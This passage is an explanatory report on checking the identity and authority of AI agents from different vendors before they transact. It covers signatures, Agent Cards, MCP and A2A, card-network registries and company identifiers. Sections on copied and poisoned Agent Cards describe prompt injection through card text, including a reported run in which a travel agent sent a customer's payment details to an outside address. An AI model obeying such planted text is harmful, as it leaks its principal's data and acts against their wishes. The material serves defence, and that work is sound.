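# Verifying the identity and authority of AI agents from different vendors before they transact

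## What has to be checked before two agents transact

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as calling a service or placing an order. Companies and shoppers use agents to buy goods, book travel and fetch data, and one company's agent may have to deal with another company's agent that runs on a different vendor's systems. Anyone who receives a request from such an agent needs to check its identity and authority before acting on the request. Authentication is the check that a party is who it claims to be. Authorisation is permission to take a given action, or the check that such permission exists. Both are old problems in computing, but agents make them harder because the software that sends the request also decides what to ask for.

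Suppose a manufacturer needs 200 water pumps at 200 dollars each. Its purchasing agent, which runs on platform A, finds a supplier whose sales agent runs on platform B. The manufacturer and the supplier have never traded with each other. The two agents settle the terms, and the purchasing agent is to pay 40,000 dollars. The transaction involves seven parties, which are the manufacturer, the supplier, their two agents, the companies behind the two platforms, and the bank or card network that moves the money. The manufacturer and the supplier are principals, meaning the people or organisations for whom agents act. The companies behind the platforms are agent providers, which build or run the platforms on which agents operate.

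A credential is data that someone accepts as evidence of identity or authority. The verifier is the party that checks an agent's credentials before letting an action proceed. Different parties take this role during a single purchase. The supplier's side checks the purchasing agent before reserving stock, the manufacturer's side checks the supplier before paying, and the bank checks the instruction before debiting the account.

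### Five questions about one payment

A supplier in this position cannot tell whether the agent placing the order is genuine, acting within its limits or impersonating a real buyer, according to PYMNTS's *Why It's Time to Know Your Agent* (2026), an article in a payments trade publication. In *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*, a talk written for Nordic merchants, Birch (2026) splits the question of who placed an order into three: which agent is this, who is it acting for, and did they tell it to do this? For the pump order it helps to ask five questions, because answering one does not answer the next: which agent is this, who vouches for it, did its principal authorise this action, is that authority still in force and unused, and does the action match what the principal wanted?

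Suppose the purchasing agent signs its messages with a secret key, and the sales agent recognises the key from a request for a quote the day before. The supplier then knows it is dealing with the same agent, but it doesn't know whose agent it is. Anyone can generate a key and attach the manufacturer's name to it, and nobody the supplier trusts has confirmed that this key belongs to the manufacturer's agent.

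Suppose platform A correctly confirms that the agent belongs to the manufacturer's account, but the manufacturer set the agent up to collect quotes and never allowed it to spend money. The order is still unauthorized. Even an honest confirmation can be worth little if the chain of authority behind an agent starts with a shell company. Birch calls the credential in that case "a well-signed statement about nobody".

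The verifier has to check that an approval has not already been used or withdrawn. Suppose the manufacturer approves one payment of 40,000 dollars to the supplier for a set of pumps. The agent might pay, lose its connection before the confirmation arrives, and send the same approval again. Or a manager might cancel the project at noon, and the agent might submit the payment at one o'clock. In both cases the approval is genuine and its signature is still valid, so a verifier that checked only those things would accept a second 40,000 dollars or a payment the buyer had canceled.

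Finally, the purchase may be wrong even if the approval is genuine, current and unused. For example, the manufacturer may want pumps fit for drinking water, but its agent orders a wastewater model from the same supplier at the same price. The order is within every limit the manufacturer set. A misreading could cause this error, and so could prompt injection, which is text from a third party, planted for instance in a product description, that makes an agent act against its principal's wishes. The supplier would struggle to catch the error because it sees the order but not what the manufacturer wanted.

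Johnny Ayers, who runs the identity company Socure, gives a different list of four capabilities in an article that PYMNTS summarises: establishing who and what the agent is, confirming what it may do, keeping it accountable for each action, and monitoring its behaviour against approved limits. Much of the value of accountability and monitoring comes after an action, when the parties want to know what happened or whether to trust the agent again, and they help little once a 40,000-dollar transfer has left the account.

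### The payer's side of the check

The purchasing agent has to run the same checks on the sales agent, and also has to check that the account number on the invoice belongs to the supplier. Even if the sales agent belongs to the real supplier, a thief could have altered the invoice in transit to show their own account number. A payment to that account would be correctly authorised by every test above, but the manufacturer would still owe the supplier 40,000 dollars.

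Birch says a buyer's agent will need to know whether any merchant is a real business, whether it is the business it claims to be, and whether the bank account is the right one. He expects agents to be much stricter than people about a lookalike web address or a missing tax number. That seems plausible for an agent whose provider has built in those checks, but a language model that only reads the supplier's page has no independent evidence that the page is accurate.

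### Why logins and company accounts fall short

Much of the web still relies on a login page. PYMNTS's *Startups Raise $515 Million to Build AI Agents Their Own Internet* (2026) says that the web's search engines, browsers and phone lines are designed for a person reading a screen at human speed. A password shows that someone typed what the account holder knows, and a code sent to a phone shows that someone has the phone. If an employee gives the purchasing agent her password for the supplier's shop, the supplier cannot tell the agent from the employee. It also cannot give the agent less authority than she has, or block the agent without blocking her too.

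Card payments have a similar gap because they respond to a human user at the point of sale. According to BetaNews' *Visa says AI agents will complete shopping purchases for you in 2026*, supporting agents would require the system to recognise and authorise software that acts under the cardholder's instructions, such as spending limits, approved merchants or product categories.

Companies usually use a central directory. An administrator creates an account for each employee and program, assigns its permissions, and deletes it when the employee leaves or the program is retired. Every service in the company relies on that directory. But nobody administers both the manufacturer and the supplier, so the supplier's systems can't rely on the manufacturer's directory. Long-standing partners handle this manually, by signing contracts and creating special accounts for each other's staff. Setting this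 up with each supplier would take too long for a purchasing agent that compares forty of them in an afternoon.

Company systems also tend to check whether a user may access a system, but before an agent transacts, they need to check the specific action. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes access control, which governs what data a system may reach, from action control, which governs, at the moment of action, what the system may infer, which tools it may use and what it may do. A company that gives an employee access to the payments screen relies on her judgement about each payment. When an agent uses that screen, the company has to check each payment, including its amount, its payee and the order it pays for.

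### What agents buy today

These gaps have become practical problems within a few months. Forter, a company that screens online orders for fraud, reports in *Agentic BFCM* (2026) that agent orders with merchants on its network ran at 197 times their 2025 peak-season level from 26 to 30 November 2026, around Black Friday and Cyber Monday. The average agent order was 218 dollars, compared with 98 dollars for direct purchases. Forter doesn't give the number of orders, so the multiple shows how fast agent buying grew but little about its size.

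In the week of 23 November, AI agents placed 80% of their orders through stores' own pages, filling the cart and typing the payment details as a shopper would. They placed the other 20% through a commerce protocol, which lets a store give the agent direct access to its checkout. In the week of 7 September, only 15% of agent orders had gone through stores' pages. Between those dates Meta introduced Muse, an agent that uses those pages. Forter first detected it in the week of 21 September, and by the last week of November it placed 53% of agent orders. An ordinary checkout form has no field for an agent's identity or the limits of its authority, so agent orders have grown mostly where merchants learn least about who is buying.

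Stripe, which processes payments for online businesses, reported that purchases through AI agents reached an annual rate of more than 1 billion dollars over the same weekend, 115 times the level of 1 September (FinWave Japan, *Stripe、BFCMのAIエージェント購買額は9月1日比115倍 小売・旅行が中心*, 2026). That is about 2.7 million dollars a day during the busiest shopping days of the year, and a calmer week may bring less. By the same arithmetic, the figure for 1 September was roughly 24,000 dollars a day, less than the single payment for the pumps.

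The card networks have said more about readiness than about volume. Visa announced in December 2025 that it and its partners had completed hundreds of agent-initiated transactions. Birch reports that by July 2026 Visa had live agent transactions across Europe with more than 30 card issuers and merchants, and that Mastercard says all its European issuers can now support Agent Pay, its own programme for such payments. Visa describes each of its European transactions as "directly linked to a verified user and their explicit instruction". Birch welcomes these schemes but objects that they cover only card payments. A merchant may learn from them that a network has registered the agent, but it still lacks legally valid evidence, usable outside that network, of whom the agent acts for and what it may do for them.

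In early September, Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, said in PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t* (2026) that consumers were shopping with AI but not yet giving agents control of payment. The November counts make that look dated, although Forter counts any order an agent placed, so shoppers may still have approved the total first. The counts also mostly cover consumer shopping, and only 4% of agent orders on Forter's network exceeded 1,000 dollars. Birch says purchasing between businesses is a growing share of agent activity but gives no figure, so a 40,000-dollar order between companies is well outside what these counts cover.

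### Keys, signatures, hashes, certificates and tokens

The protocols of 2025 and 2026 build their checks from decades-old cryptographic components. The basic one is a key pair. The owner keeps the private key, which is a secret number. The owner's software uses it to compute the public key, which anyone may have. There is no known practical way to compute the private key from the public key.

A digital signature is a value *s* = Sign(*sk*, *m*) that the signer computes from a message *m* and a private key *sk*, then sends with the message. Anyone with the matching public key *pk* can check it by computing Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*), which returns true or false. If someone changes 40,000 to 400,000 in the signed message, or puts in another account number, the result is false. A true result shows that whoever holds the private key signed exactly this message, but it does not identify the holder.

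A hash function turns a file of any length into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits, and nobody has found two inputs that give the same output, so in practice the hash identifies the file. The manufacturer's approval can therefore contain the hash of the pump order instead of the whole order. If the sales agent later swaps in a different pump, the new order's hash won't match the one in the approval.

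A certificate is a statement, signed by an issuer, that a public key belongs to a particular company or web address. The verifier needs the issuer's public key to check the certificate, and may need a second certificate to trust that key. This chain ends at a trust anchor, a key or body that the verifier trusts from the outset. Web browsers come with a list of trust anchors, so they can accept a shop's certificate on a first visit. There is no comparable list of bodies that may vouch for purchasing agents.

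An access token is a credential, usually short-lived, that lets its holder use a named service within stated limits. The supplier might issue one that lets the purchasing agent place orders for an hour. Anyone who holds a bearer token can use it, so a thief who copies one can use it until it expires. Other tokens are tied to a public key, and the holder must sign each request with the matching private key, so a copied token is useless without that key.

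With these parts, the supplier can establish which agent sent a request, who vouches for it and what its principal signed. They don't show whether an approval has already been used, because a copy of a signed approval passes the same checks as the original. Somebody therefore has to keep a record of what the agent has already spent. The signature checks also don't show whether the signed approval is for the right pump.

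### MCP and A2A

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open protocol for connecting AI applications to tools, data and services. A program called an MCP server lists its tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it needs. The model picks a tool, the application sends the call, and the server returns the result. The purchasing agent might use one MCP server to read the manufacturer's stock levels and another to enter an order in the supplier's system. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, released MCP in November 2024 and gave it about a year later to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry consortium under the Linux Foundation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Biggest ever MCP update brings metadata, cybersecurity enhancements* (2026). McCaffrey's *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* (2026) calls it the standard method for connecting agents to external tools, data and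 applications. Developers download its software kits more than 400 million times a month, four times the rate at the start of the year, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). The 2026-07-28 release, the largest since the launch, tightened MCP's rules for authorisation, which build on OAuth, a general standard for issuing access tokens.

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is an open protocol that lets agents find one another and exchange tasks. An agent publishes an Agent Card, a file with its name, address, skills and accepted forms of authentication. Another agent reads the card and sends it a task, such as a request to quote for 200 pumps, and the two exchange messages until the work is done. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), Google launched A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June, IBM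 merged a rival protocol into it that August, and the first stable version followed in March 2026 with an option to sign the cards. The Agentic AI Foundation took over the protocol in August 2026. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations supported A2A by April 2026, but an organisation can support the standard without using it to trade with strangers.

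MCP suits a tool with fixed inputs and outputs, while A2A suits an agent that makes its own choices out of sight. A second article from the Agentic AI Foundation gives the example of a planning agent that delegates a task to a vendor's agent it has not dealt with before. The article points out that A2A does not describe what the vendor's agent calls inside its own process. The manufacturer would therefore not learn from A2A whether the sales agent had passed its order details to, say, an outside credit checker. A2A also does not establish whether the manufacturer approved the 40,000 dollars. For payments, Google Cloud and PayPal add a separate layer of mandates, which are signed records of what a user has authorised an agent to buy or pay. When Google gave A2A away, it listed trustworthy agent identity and delegated authority among the topics that still needed open standards alongside the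 protocol.

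## How agents are named and described

An identifier for an AI agent can refer to several things. In the pump order, it might refer to platform A, to the version of the language model behind the purchasing agent, to the purchasing agent as the manufacturer set it up, to the single run that negotiated this order, or to the key that signs the agent's messages. These change on different schedules. Platform A may keep its name for years and serve thousands of customers under it, while a single run may last ten minutes. The manufacturer may replace a key every month without changing anything else about the agent.

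Suppose the supplier has filled fifty orders from the manufacturer's purchasing agent, and the manufacturer paid for all of them on time. The supplier now lets the agent order up to 50,000 dollars of stock without a phone call. Over a weekend the manufacturer moves the agent to a cheaper model and tells it to accept substitutes if they ship sooner. On Monday the agent has the same name, key and address, so the supplier can't tell that anything has changed. The supplier still knows whose agent it is and whom to bill, but the fifty good orders were placed by different software. The new version may misread product pages more often or be easier to manipulate with planted text.

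### IDs for single runs of an agent

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), an early proposal, would give an ID to each instance of an AI system, roughly one user's session with it. Two instances of the same system can behave differently because their users gave them different instructions or an attacker hijacked one. An ID consists of an identifier, which is a unique string, and attributes, which are any facts that might help someone decide how to deal with the instance.

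Chan and colleagues' identifier has two parts, one for the system and one for the instance. If the underlying model changes, the system part should change too, so the supplier would have noticed the switch to a cheaper model. A change of instructions is harder to show. Chan and colleagues say an ID could include the instructions, but note that these may contain sensitive information. The manufacturer, for example, would not want the supplier to read that its agent may pay up to 230 dollars a pump.

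For a first version, they suggest attaching a system card (the developer's account of what the system can do and how it performed in tests), a database of past incidents, and links to any instances that created this one or were created by it. The links would help if the purchasing agent started a second agent to handle the payment and that agent misbehaved.

An ID is useful only if whoever receives it can verify it. The paper lists three threats. Someone could alter an ID in transit, invent an ID and claim that platform A issued it, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Encrypted connections protect against alteration, and a signature from platform A protects against invented IDs. Preventing the misuse of a genuine ID requires tying it to the messages of the agent it describes.

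A verifiable ID can still contain wrong information. As of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the system card, so an ID that linked to the card would have described an older model. The paper leaves open how a reader decides whether to trust the ID's author. It supports its case with hypothetical scenarios and recommends limited experiments in settings such as large financial transactions, where services would still admit agents without IDs.

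### What an Agent Card contains

The Agent Card in A2A is less fine-grained. It describes an agent as its publisher set it up, and every run of that agent shares the same card. In version 1.0 of the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, a card has fourteen fields, eight of them required.

| Field | Compulsory? | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| name | Yes | A readable name, such as "Pump Sales Agent" |
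| description | Yes | What the agent does, in ordinary language |
| supportedInterfaces | Yes | The addresses that accept requests, each with its message format and A2A version, in order of preference |
| version | Yes | The publisher's version number for the agent |
| capabilities | Yes | Optional A2A features, such as sending results piece by piece |
| defaultInputModes | Yes | The file types the agent accepts |
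| defaultOutputModes | Yes | The file types it returns |
| skills | Yes | The tasks it offers, each with an ID, name, description and keywords, and perhaps sample requests |
| provider | No | The name and website of the organisation behind the agent |
| documentationUrl | No | The address of a manual |
| iconUrl | No | The address of a picture |
| securitySchemes | No | The kinds of login or token the agent accepts |
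| securityRequirements | No | Which of these a caller has to use |
| signatures | No | Digital signatures over the rest of the card |

The card has no field for the model or its instructions, and the publisher decides when to change the version number. A weekend switch like the manufacturer's could therefore leave the card unchanged. The provider's name is also just text that the publisher typed in.

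A2A requires an Agent Card only from agents that receive tasks. In the pump order, the sales agent needs a card, but the purchasing agent doesn't. The buyer can therefore use the card to check the sales agent, while the supplier has to judge the purchasing agent by the credentials that agent obtains outside A2A and sends with each request.

The purchasing agent can find a supplier's card at a fixed location on the supplier's domain, `/.well-known/agent-card.json`, or by searching a catalogue. The manufacturer can also enter the card's address by hand. A publisher can leave some details off the public card and offer a fuller one to callers that have logged in.

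### Signing a card and checking the signature

An encrypted web connection lets the purchasing agent check which server it is talking to, but the card may have come from a catalogue or from a copy saved last month. A signature stays with the card wherever it goes, as AG2's *Card Signing*, the documentation of a software framework for building agents, explains. Suppose the supplier wants to sign this small card. (A real card would give the full secure web address.)

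```
{
  "name": "Pump Sales Agent",
  "description": "Sells water pumps",
  "version": "1.0",
  "supportedInterfaces": [
    {"url": "sales.example/a2a",
     "protocolBinding": "JSONRPC",
     "protocolVersion": "1.0"}
  ],
  "capabilities": {"streaming": false, "extensions": []},
  "defaultInputModes": ["text/plain"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["text/plain"],
  "skills": [
    {"id": "quote", "name": "Quote",
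     "description": "Quotes a price", "tags": ["pumps"]}
  ]
}
```

The card is in JSON, a text format for structured data. Two programs can write the same JSON data with different spacing or with the fields in a different order, and a signature over one version would fail on the other. The supplier's software therefore first puts the card into a canonical form, meaning a single agreed way of writing it. It leaves out the signatures field and any optional field that is merely empty, such as the list of extensions here. Then it applies a standard called RFC 8785, which sorts the fields by name, removes the spacing between them and fixes how to write numbers. The result is one line of text, broken here to fit the page:

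```
{"capabilities":{"streaming":false},
"defaultInputModes":["text/plain"],
"defaultOutputModes":["text/plain"],
"description":"Sells water pumps","name":"Pump Sales Agent",
"skills":[{"description":"Quotes a price","id":"quote",
"name":"Quote","tags":["pumps"]}],
"supportedInterfaces":[{"protocolBinding":"JSONRPC",
"protocolVersion":"1.0","url":"sales.example/a2a"}],
"version":"1.0"}
```

Next the software writes a short header that gives the signing algorithm, a label for the key (say `key-1`) and, if the supplier likes, an address where anyone can download the public key. Under RFC 7515, the standard for JSON Web Signatures, the message to sign is

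*m* = B(header) + "." + B(canonical card),

where B is an encoding that turns any text into letters, digits, hyphens and underscores. The supplier computes *s* = Sign(*sk*, *m*) with its private key *sk*, adds the encoded header and *s* to the card's signatures field, and publishes the public key *pk* at the address in the header.

To check the signature, the purchasing agent's software reads the key's label and address from the header and downloads *pk*, or looks the key up in its own list of trusted keys. It then removes the signatures and the empty fields, puts the rest into canonical form, rebuilds *m* and computes Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*). If nobody has altered the card, the result is true.

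If a thief changes the address from `sales.example/a2a` to `sa1es.example/a2a`, with a digit 1 in place of the letter l, the purchasing agent's software rebuilds a different message *m′*, and Verify(*pk*, *m′*, *s*) returns false. The thief can't produce a matching signature without *sk*. An extra line break between two fields wouldn't change the result, because the canonical form removes it. Both sides have to follow the same rules, because a program that puts the empty list of extensions back in before checking will reject a genuine card.

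When the supplier replaces its key, it can publish signatures from both the old and new keys for a while. AG2's software accepts a card if it can verify at least one signature, so customers that know only the old key can keep ordering.

### Copied cards

Security researchers have reported two main ways to abuse Agent Cards. Palo Alto Networks' *Safeguarding AI Agents* calls one of them shadowing, in which an attacker clones or mimics a legitimate agent. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes a version in which the attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address. The purchasing agent sees the correct name, skills and company, but sends the order to the attacker. Ghumare warns developers that using an unverified card means connecting to a URL chosen by a stranger.

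If the thief leaves the supplier's signature on the copy, the check fails, as in the example. But the thief can delete the signature instead. Signing and checking are both optional in A2A, and a client that accepts unsigned cards will accept the copy. To prevent this, AG2 rejects every unsigned card once a developer turns on signature checking. The purchasing agent can then deal only with sellers that sign their cards.

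The thief can also sign the copy with their own key and put the address of their own key file in the header. The purchasing agent downloads the thief's public key, and the check succeeds because nobody has altered the card since the thief signed it. To catch the thief, the purchasing agent needs to know from another source which key or domain belongs to the supplier. Ghumare therefore tells developers to check the signature and then decide separately whether to delegate work to the organisation behind the key.

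The protection a signature gives also depends on where the supplier publishes its keys. Bernstein, a software project that signs its card, publishes the keys for checking it under the same address as the card. A reader who finds a copy in a catalogue or cache can check it with the key from the source. However, someone who takes over the server could replace the card and the keys together. A buyer that saved the key from an earlier order would notice the change.

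The card format also does not include an expiry date. If the supplier moves its agent to a new domain and lets the old one lapse, a thief could register the old domain and circulate the old card, which still carries a genuine signature. The specification forbids clients from using expired or revoked keys, so the supplier could revoke the old key, but this works only if its customers learn that the key has been revoked.

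### Cards that carry instructions

The other form of abuse is prompt injection through the card's text. A language model reads the name, description and skills to decide which agent suits the task, so a publisher can write instructions to the model in those fields. Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026) describes attacks of this kind that the company built into its network-testing product. In these attacks, text in a remote agent's card leads the model reading it to plan tool calls that its user never asked for. Semiconductor Engineering's *Agent Card Poisoning* reports a run in which a travel-booking agent, as the first step of its plan, sent the customer's name, travel details and payment card information to an outside address specified in the agent card.

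A card can also be misleading without containing any instructions. In LevelBlue's *Agent in the Middle*, a security researcher set up a model that chooses the most suitable agent for each task based on the agents' cards. He wanted the model to choose a malicious agent every time because its card overstated its skills, which would give that agent all the user's data. Such an agent could also return false results, such as a made-up price comparison that steers the pump order to an accomplice.

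Signatures don't prevent this attack because the attacker publishes the card and can sign it properly. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) instead checked each card's wording with a separate language model. The model had no tools or memory, so a card that hijacked it could not make it take any action. The best of nine models, GPT-5.5, caught 97.0% of 600 attacks planted for the test in copies of 60 real cards, and wrongly flagged one of the 60 originals.

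Screening was less accurate on unmodified cards from the public web. Two people read 310 valid ones and judged 282 harmless, 27 suspicious and one malicious. GPT-5.5 caught 25 of the 28 bad cards but also flagged 14 harmless ones, so more than a third of its alarms were false. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but flagged nearly half of the harmless cards, which would cut a purchasing agent off from many honest sellers. The choice of model matters a great deal, since the nine models caught between 25.8% and 92.3% of another set of 260 invented malicious or suspicious cards.

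The one malicious card belonged to an agent called Einstein, which covers cryptocurrency. Its otherwise ordinary marketing text included the statement that "Einstein should be the top recommendation" for certain requests. This is closer to aggressive advertising than to theft, and the study did not test whether any real agent obeyed it. Judging cards by their wording would also miss a fraudster who writes a modest, accurate-sounding card and then never ships the pumps.

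### How many cards exist, and how many have signatures

Public Agent Cards are still rare. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues found their 310 by trying 36.1 million domains, or about one card per 116,000 domains. Most of those domains have no reason to run an agent, so a narrower search is more informative. In *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*, Lane (2026) tried 22,341 web hosts from a catalogue of companies that offer services to other programs. Of the 20,185 that answered, only 65 providers served a card. Interest in A2A is much wider, with the Agentic AI Foundation reporting roughly 25,000 stars, a kind of public bookmark, on the specification's repository. Some organisations that support A2A may use cards only inside their own networks, where neither search could find them.

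Neither search counted signatures. AgentLair (2026), a company that audits cards, says that almost no publishers sign their cards or publish the keys needed to check a signature. This is an impression, and the company has an interest in finding faults in cards, but the claim is plausible because signing is optional and its exact rules date from March 2026. If the claim is right, a purchasing agent that required signatures could buy from very few sellers.

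### Other ways to name and find an agent

Decentralised identifiers, a World Wide Web Consortium standard, are meant to give an agent a name that doesn't depend on one platform. The name is a string that starts with `did:`, followed by the method for looking it up. The lookup returns a document that lists the agent's public keys and may also list its addresses. In the `did:key` method, the name is an encoding of the public key itself, so nobody has to run a directory, but the agent needs a new name whenever it changes its key. In the `did:web` method, the name contains a domain, and the document sits on that domain's server. The agent's owner can then change keys and keep the name, but anyone who takes over the server can change the keys too. Neither method shows that the name's owner is the business it claims to be.

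Agent Identity and Discovery (AID) is a draft that uses the domain name system, the directory that turns domain names into network addresses. A company adds a short text record under the label `_agent` in its domain, giving its agent's address and the protocol the agent uses, such as A2A or MCP. The record can also hold a public key, which a client can use to check the server at that address. AID lets a buyer find the agent of a company whose domain the buyer already knows, but it doesn't establish whether the company is honest. That is left to registries and other bodies that vouch for agents. Some access-token systems also use a web address as a program's identifier. The similarly named Agent Identity Protocol mostly covers how one agent passes authority to another.

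Nandakumar and Jennings (2026), in *SD Agent*, propose a card that shows different readers different fields. Their SD-Card uses selective disclosure, which means showing a verifier only some fields of a signed credential while the signature still checks. A registry that issues the card replaces each optional field with a hash. For the provider field it computes

*d* = SHA-256(B([salt, "provider", value])),

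where the salt is a random string, and it signs the card with *d* in place of the value. To reveal its provider, the agent sends the salt and the value along with the card. The verifier recomputes the hash and compares it with *d*. The salt is needed because a reader could otherwise hash the names of a few hundred likely companies and see which one matched.

The SD-Card also includes the agent's public key and an expiry date. When an agent presents its card, it signs a short statement containing the time, the intended reader and a hash of what it has revealed, and the reader must reject statements more than five minutes old. Someone who copies the card can't sign such a statement without the agent's private key. An ordinary Agent Card offers no comparable proof, since anyone can download it. The proposal is at an early stage. Its examples use an older version of A2A, it doesn't specify how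 registries should decide what to issue, and this version of the draft expired on 1 September 2026.

### The privacy cost of a stable name

The supplier in the weekend example wanted a name that stays the same, because without one it can't connect today's agent to fifty paid orders. A stable name also lets others track the agent, which Chan and colleagues compare to the way cookies track people across websites. If the purchasing agent shows one identifier to forty pump sellers in an afternoon, the sellers could share their records, work out that the manufacturer needs 200 pumps quickly, and raise their prices. The agent's card or ID doesn't have to contain any details of the purchase, because the sellers can record them themselves.

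A platform's table linking identifiers to customers creates a further risk, because hackers could steal it or a government could demand it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that leaked logs of what each agent has done could help attackers pick out the most valuable targets. An agent that regularly pays $40,000 invoices would be one of them.

Selective disclosure solves only part of this problem. Nandakumar and Jennings say that different readers cannot link an agent's presentations of its SD-Card, but two sellers could do so by comparing either the agent's identifier or its public key. The format always reveals both, however few other fields the agent shows, and it requires the identifier to stay the same when a registry issues a new card.

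The manufacturer could use a different identifier and key for each seller. Each seller could then build up its own history with the agent, but a new seller would learn nothing from the agent's good record elsewhere. Someone would also have to be able to link the identifiers if an order went wrong. Platform A is the obvious candidate, but it would again have to keep the table that hackers and governments might want.

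## Who vouches for an agent

A supplier that has never dealt with the manufacturer can't judge the purchasing agent by past orders, so it needs a statement about the agent from someone it already trusts. Certificate companies, agent platforms, card networks, company registers and identity firms all offer or plan such statements, but these organizations check very different things. Before relying on a statement, the supplier should find out what the issuer checked, what the statement covers, who can withdraw it, and who bears the loss if it is wrong.

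### Control of a web domain

The cheapest check is whether the manufacturer controls a web domain. To get a certificate for `buyer.example`, the manufacturer asks a certificate authority for a random value and puts it in a file on the domain's server or in the domain's records. If the authority finds the value there, it signs a certificate that links the domain to the manufacturer's public key. The process takes minutes and is often free.

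The certificate doesn't show who controls the domain, so a thief who registers `buyer-pumps.example` can get an equally valid one the same day. The authority would have made no error, because it promised only to check that the applicant controls the domain. Some authorities also sell certificates that name a company after checking its registration, which is closer to what the supplier needs.

An authority can revoke a certificate, and since March 2026 no new web certificate may last more than 200 days. If an authority fails, browser makers can remove it from their lists of trusted authorities. They removed the Dutch authority DigiNotar in 2011, after an intruder used its systems to issue more than 500 false certificates, and DigiNotar went bankrupt within weeks. Authorities therefore have a strong reason to be careful, but the penalty would not compensate a supplier that shipped pumps to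 a thief. For the pump order, domain control helps most if the supplier got the manufacturer's domain from an independent source, such as a trade directory.

### The company that runs the agent

Platform A knows which customer account the purchasing agent belongs to and can sign a statement confirming it. The value of the statement depends on how platform A checked the customer at sign-up. It may have asked only for an email address and a payment card, or it may have checked the company's registration and the employee's right to open the account. The signature is of the same kind in either case, so the supplier has to learn about the checks some other way.

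The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google and a group of payment companies launched in 2025, relies at first on lists of trusted providers that each party draws up by hand. A merchant, for example, lists the shopping agents it will deal with and the wallets or other companies it trusts to hold shoppers' payment details. AP2's designers expect automatic checks, such as proof of domain ownership, to take over later.

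A manufacturer that compares forty suppliers would need platform A to be on all forty suppliers' lists. A large platform may manage that, but a new one may not be on any. A list of platforms also contains no information about their customers. If a shell company on platform A cheats a supplier, platform A can close the account, but the supplier can only use its own list to block the company by removing platform A, which also blocks all the platform's honest customers.

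Compensation is doubtful too. *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026), a working paper from GLEIF, the foundation that runs a global register of companies, cites lawyers who expect terms of service to shift as much responsibility as possible onto end users. It also cites British regulators' concern that customers may become locked in when companies that deploy agents set up their own identity controls.

### Admission to the card networks' directories

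A card network can check a provider once on behalf of all the merchants that take its cards. Visa requires the provider of a shopping agent to join its Intelligent Commerce programme, meet the related certification and security requirements, and register the agent with the Visa Agent Registry Service. The provider first builds against test data, then goes through a certification stage, then handles real payments, and Visa must approve each move to the next stage. Connecting for the test stage alone takes about ten business days.

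A provider can apply directly or through an "Agent Enabler", a company that connects to Visa on behalf of several providers. The enabler must give Visa the provider's legal name, website, city, country and contact email. It must also give either a business number, such as a tax number, or details of the provider's relationship with an acquirer, the bank or payment company that handles card payments for merchants.

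According to VentureBeat, Visa vets agents against standards of trust and reliability and gives each approved agent its own signing key. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* tells merchants that a valid signature shows that the request is authentic and unaltered and that it "comes from a trustworthy source", which here means an agent Visa has approved.

In *Scaling agentic commerce with trust* (2025), Mastercard says it also registers and verifies each agent before letting it transact, and gives it "Agentic Tokens", which stand in for card details and make each payment traceable to the agent. A merchant doesn't have to write new code, because the company that relays its web traffic can recognise approved agents and block other automated visitors. The article doesn't say what Mastercard checks or why it would remove an agent.

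These directories fit the pump order poorly. Visa's programme needs an eligible card and a passkey (a login key that replaces a password) tied to the consumer's device. Two companies would more likely settle 40,000 dollars by bank transfer, since a card fee of, say, 2.5% would cost the supplier 1,000 dollars. A newer scheme, Mastercard's Agent Pay for Machines, fits better. Mastercard says the scheme gives every agent a credential, lets organisations set spending limits that software enforces, and covers several means of payment, from cards to stablecoins (digital tokens that track the value of a currency).

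### One registration for several networks

An agent provider that wants to serve both Mastercard and Visa customers has to satisfy each network, and a third company if it also wants to support digital wallets. On 10 September 2026, Ant International, Mastercard and Visa (2026) announced that they had begun work on a shared "Know-Your-Agent" framework. Ant International runs Alipay+, which links more than 50 wallets and banking apps to 150 million merchants.

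The companies want to agree on shared requirements for certifying agents, monitor agents' transactions continuously, and trace each agent to a validated operator, cardholder or business. They will work through BuildFin.ai, a platform that Singapore's central bank convened.

It is unclear how far Visa, Mastercard and Ant International will accept one another's decisions. Ant International's chief innovation officer, Jiang-Ming Yang, told CNBC that an agent registered with Ant won't need to register again with Visa or Mastercard, according to The Next Web's *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on ID checks*. In their joint announcement, the companies promise only fewer duplicate checks and common signals of trust, and say each network will keep "its own verification and decisioning processes". The Straits Times' *Payment firms Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up* (2026)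 also reports that they will keep their own approval and risk management. The announcement gives no specification or timetable, so Yang's statement is best read as an aim.

If the networks accepted one another's registrations, developers would save months of repeated work, but a fraudulent provider that got past the network with the weakest checks would have access to all three. The companies also describe the work in terms of consumer purchases, so even a finished framework might not help a pump supplier waiting for a bank transfer.

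### From a company register to an agent

The supplier mainly needs to know which company will owe it 40,000 dollars. The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code that identifies a company or other organisation. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) runs the system under the oversight of public authorities from more than 50 jurisdictions. Kech (2026), GLEIF's chief executive, says in *When AI agents transact, who stands behind them* that more than 3.4 million entities have an LEI. Kech argues that a hardware key can show which device an agent runs on, but not that the agent represents a licensed importer in Rotterdam.

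GLEIF already has a digital counterpart, the verifiable LEI (vLEI), a set of signed credentials that connect a company to the people who act for it. It now proposes an Agent Mandate Credential that would extend the chain to AI agents. For the pump order it would work like this:

1. An LEI issuer checks the manufacturer against official business records and gives it an LEI.
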